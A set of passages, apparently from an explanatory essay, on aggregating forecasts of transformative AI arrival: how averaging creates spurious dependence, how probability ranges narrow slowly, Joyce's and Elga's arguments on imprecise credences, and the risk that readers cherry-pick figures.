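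Averaging can also create opinions that no member of a group holds. Suppose one forecaster gives each of two events a 1/3 chance, another gives each a 2/3 chance, and both consider the events independent. Their average chance that both events happen is (1/9 + 4/9)/2, or about 28%. But the average chance of each event is 1/2, so independence would imply 25%. The averaged forecast therefore makes the events dependent, although both forecasters consider them independent. This is a fault if the average is meant to represent the group's opinion. If the weights are instead probabilities that each forecaster is right, the dependence is correct, because one event happening would be evidence for the forecaster who thought both events likelier, which raises the chance of the other.

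The main drawback of sets is that the range of probabilities can narrow very slowly as evidence comes in. We update each distribution in the set separately. If 2030 passes without transformative AI, biological anchors' probability for 2050 falls to 39/92, or 42%, and the insights-based model's falls to 4/96, or 4%, so the range narrows only from 39 points to 38. Even strong evidence for one model wouldn't remove the others unless they had given that evidence zero probability, so someone has to decide when a model has done badly enough to drop.

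### Does every choice imply some weighting?

A government that buys partial preparation behaves as if the chance of arrival by 2050 were between 20% and 40%. Critics can say that it has weights and just hasn't stated them, but many sets of weights give a figure in that range, and the choice doesn't single out any of them. The philosopher James Joyce adds that behaviour alone can't show whether a choice reveals what someone really wants. A person who has to choose between two options may pick one without thinking it better. If they considered the options equal, a small improvement to either would decide it, whereas someone who can't compare them may remain undecided even then.

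Adam Elga's objection is harder to answer. Suppose someone offers you two bets, one after the other. The first costs you $10 if transformative AI arrives by 2100 and pays $15 if it doesn't. The second pays $15 if it arrives and costs $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. With a range of 15–88%, each bet looks good under some models and bad under others, so you could reasonably refuse both and lose the guaranteed $5. You can avoid this by judging the bets together, since together they make money under every model. Elga replies that once the first bet is in the past, it shouldn't affect whether the second is worth taking. For a government, the practical lesson is to compare whole plans, because separate decisions made from a wide range can add up to a result that every model rates worse than an available alternative.

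A wide range also lets readers pick the figure they like. Someone who wants a large programme can quote 47%, and an opponent can quote 8% from the same table. With a single published figure, they would at least be arguing about the same number. The best protection is to publish the range with the weight each figure requires. A reader who quotes 40% then has to defend a weight of at least 0.68 on biological anchors, and one who quotes 10% has to defend a weight of no more than about 0.05.
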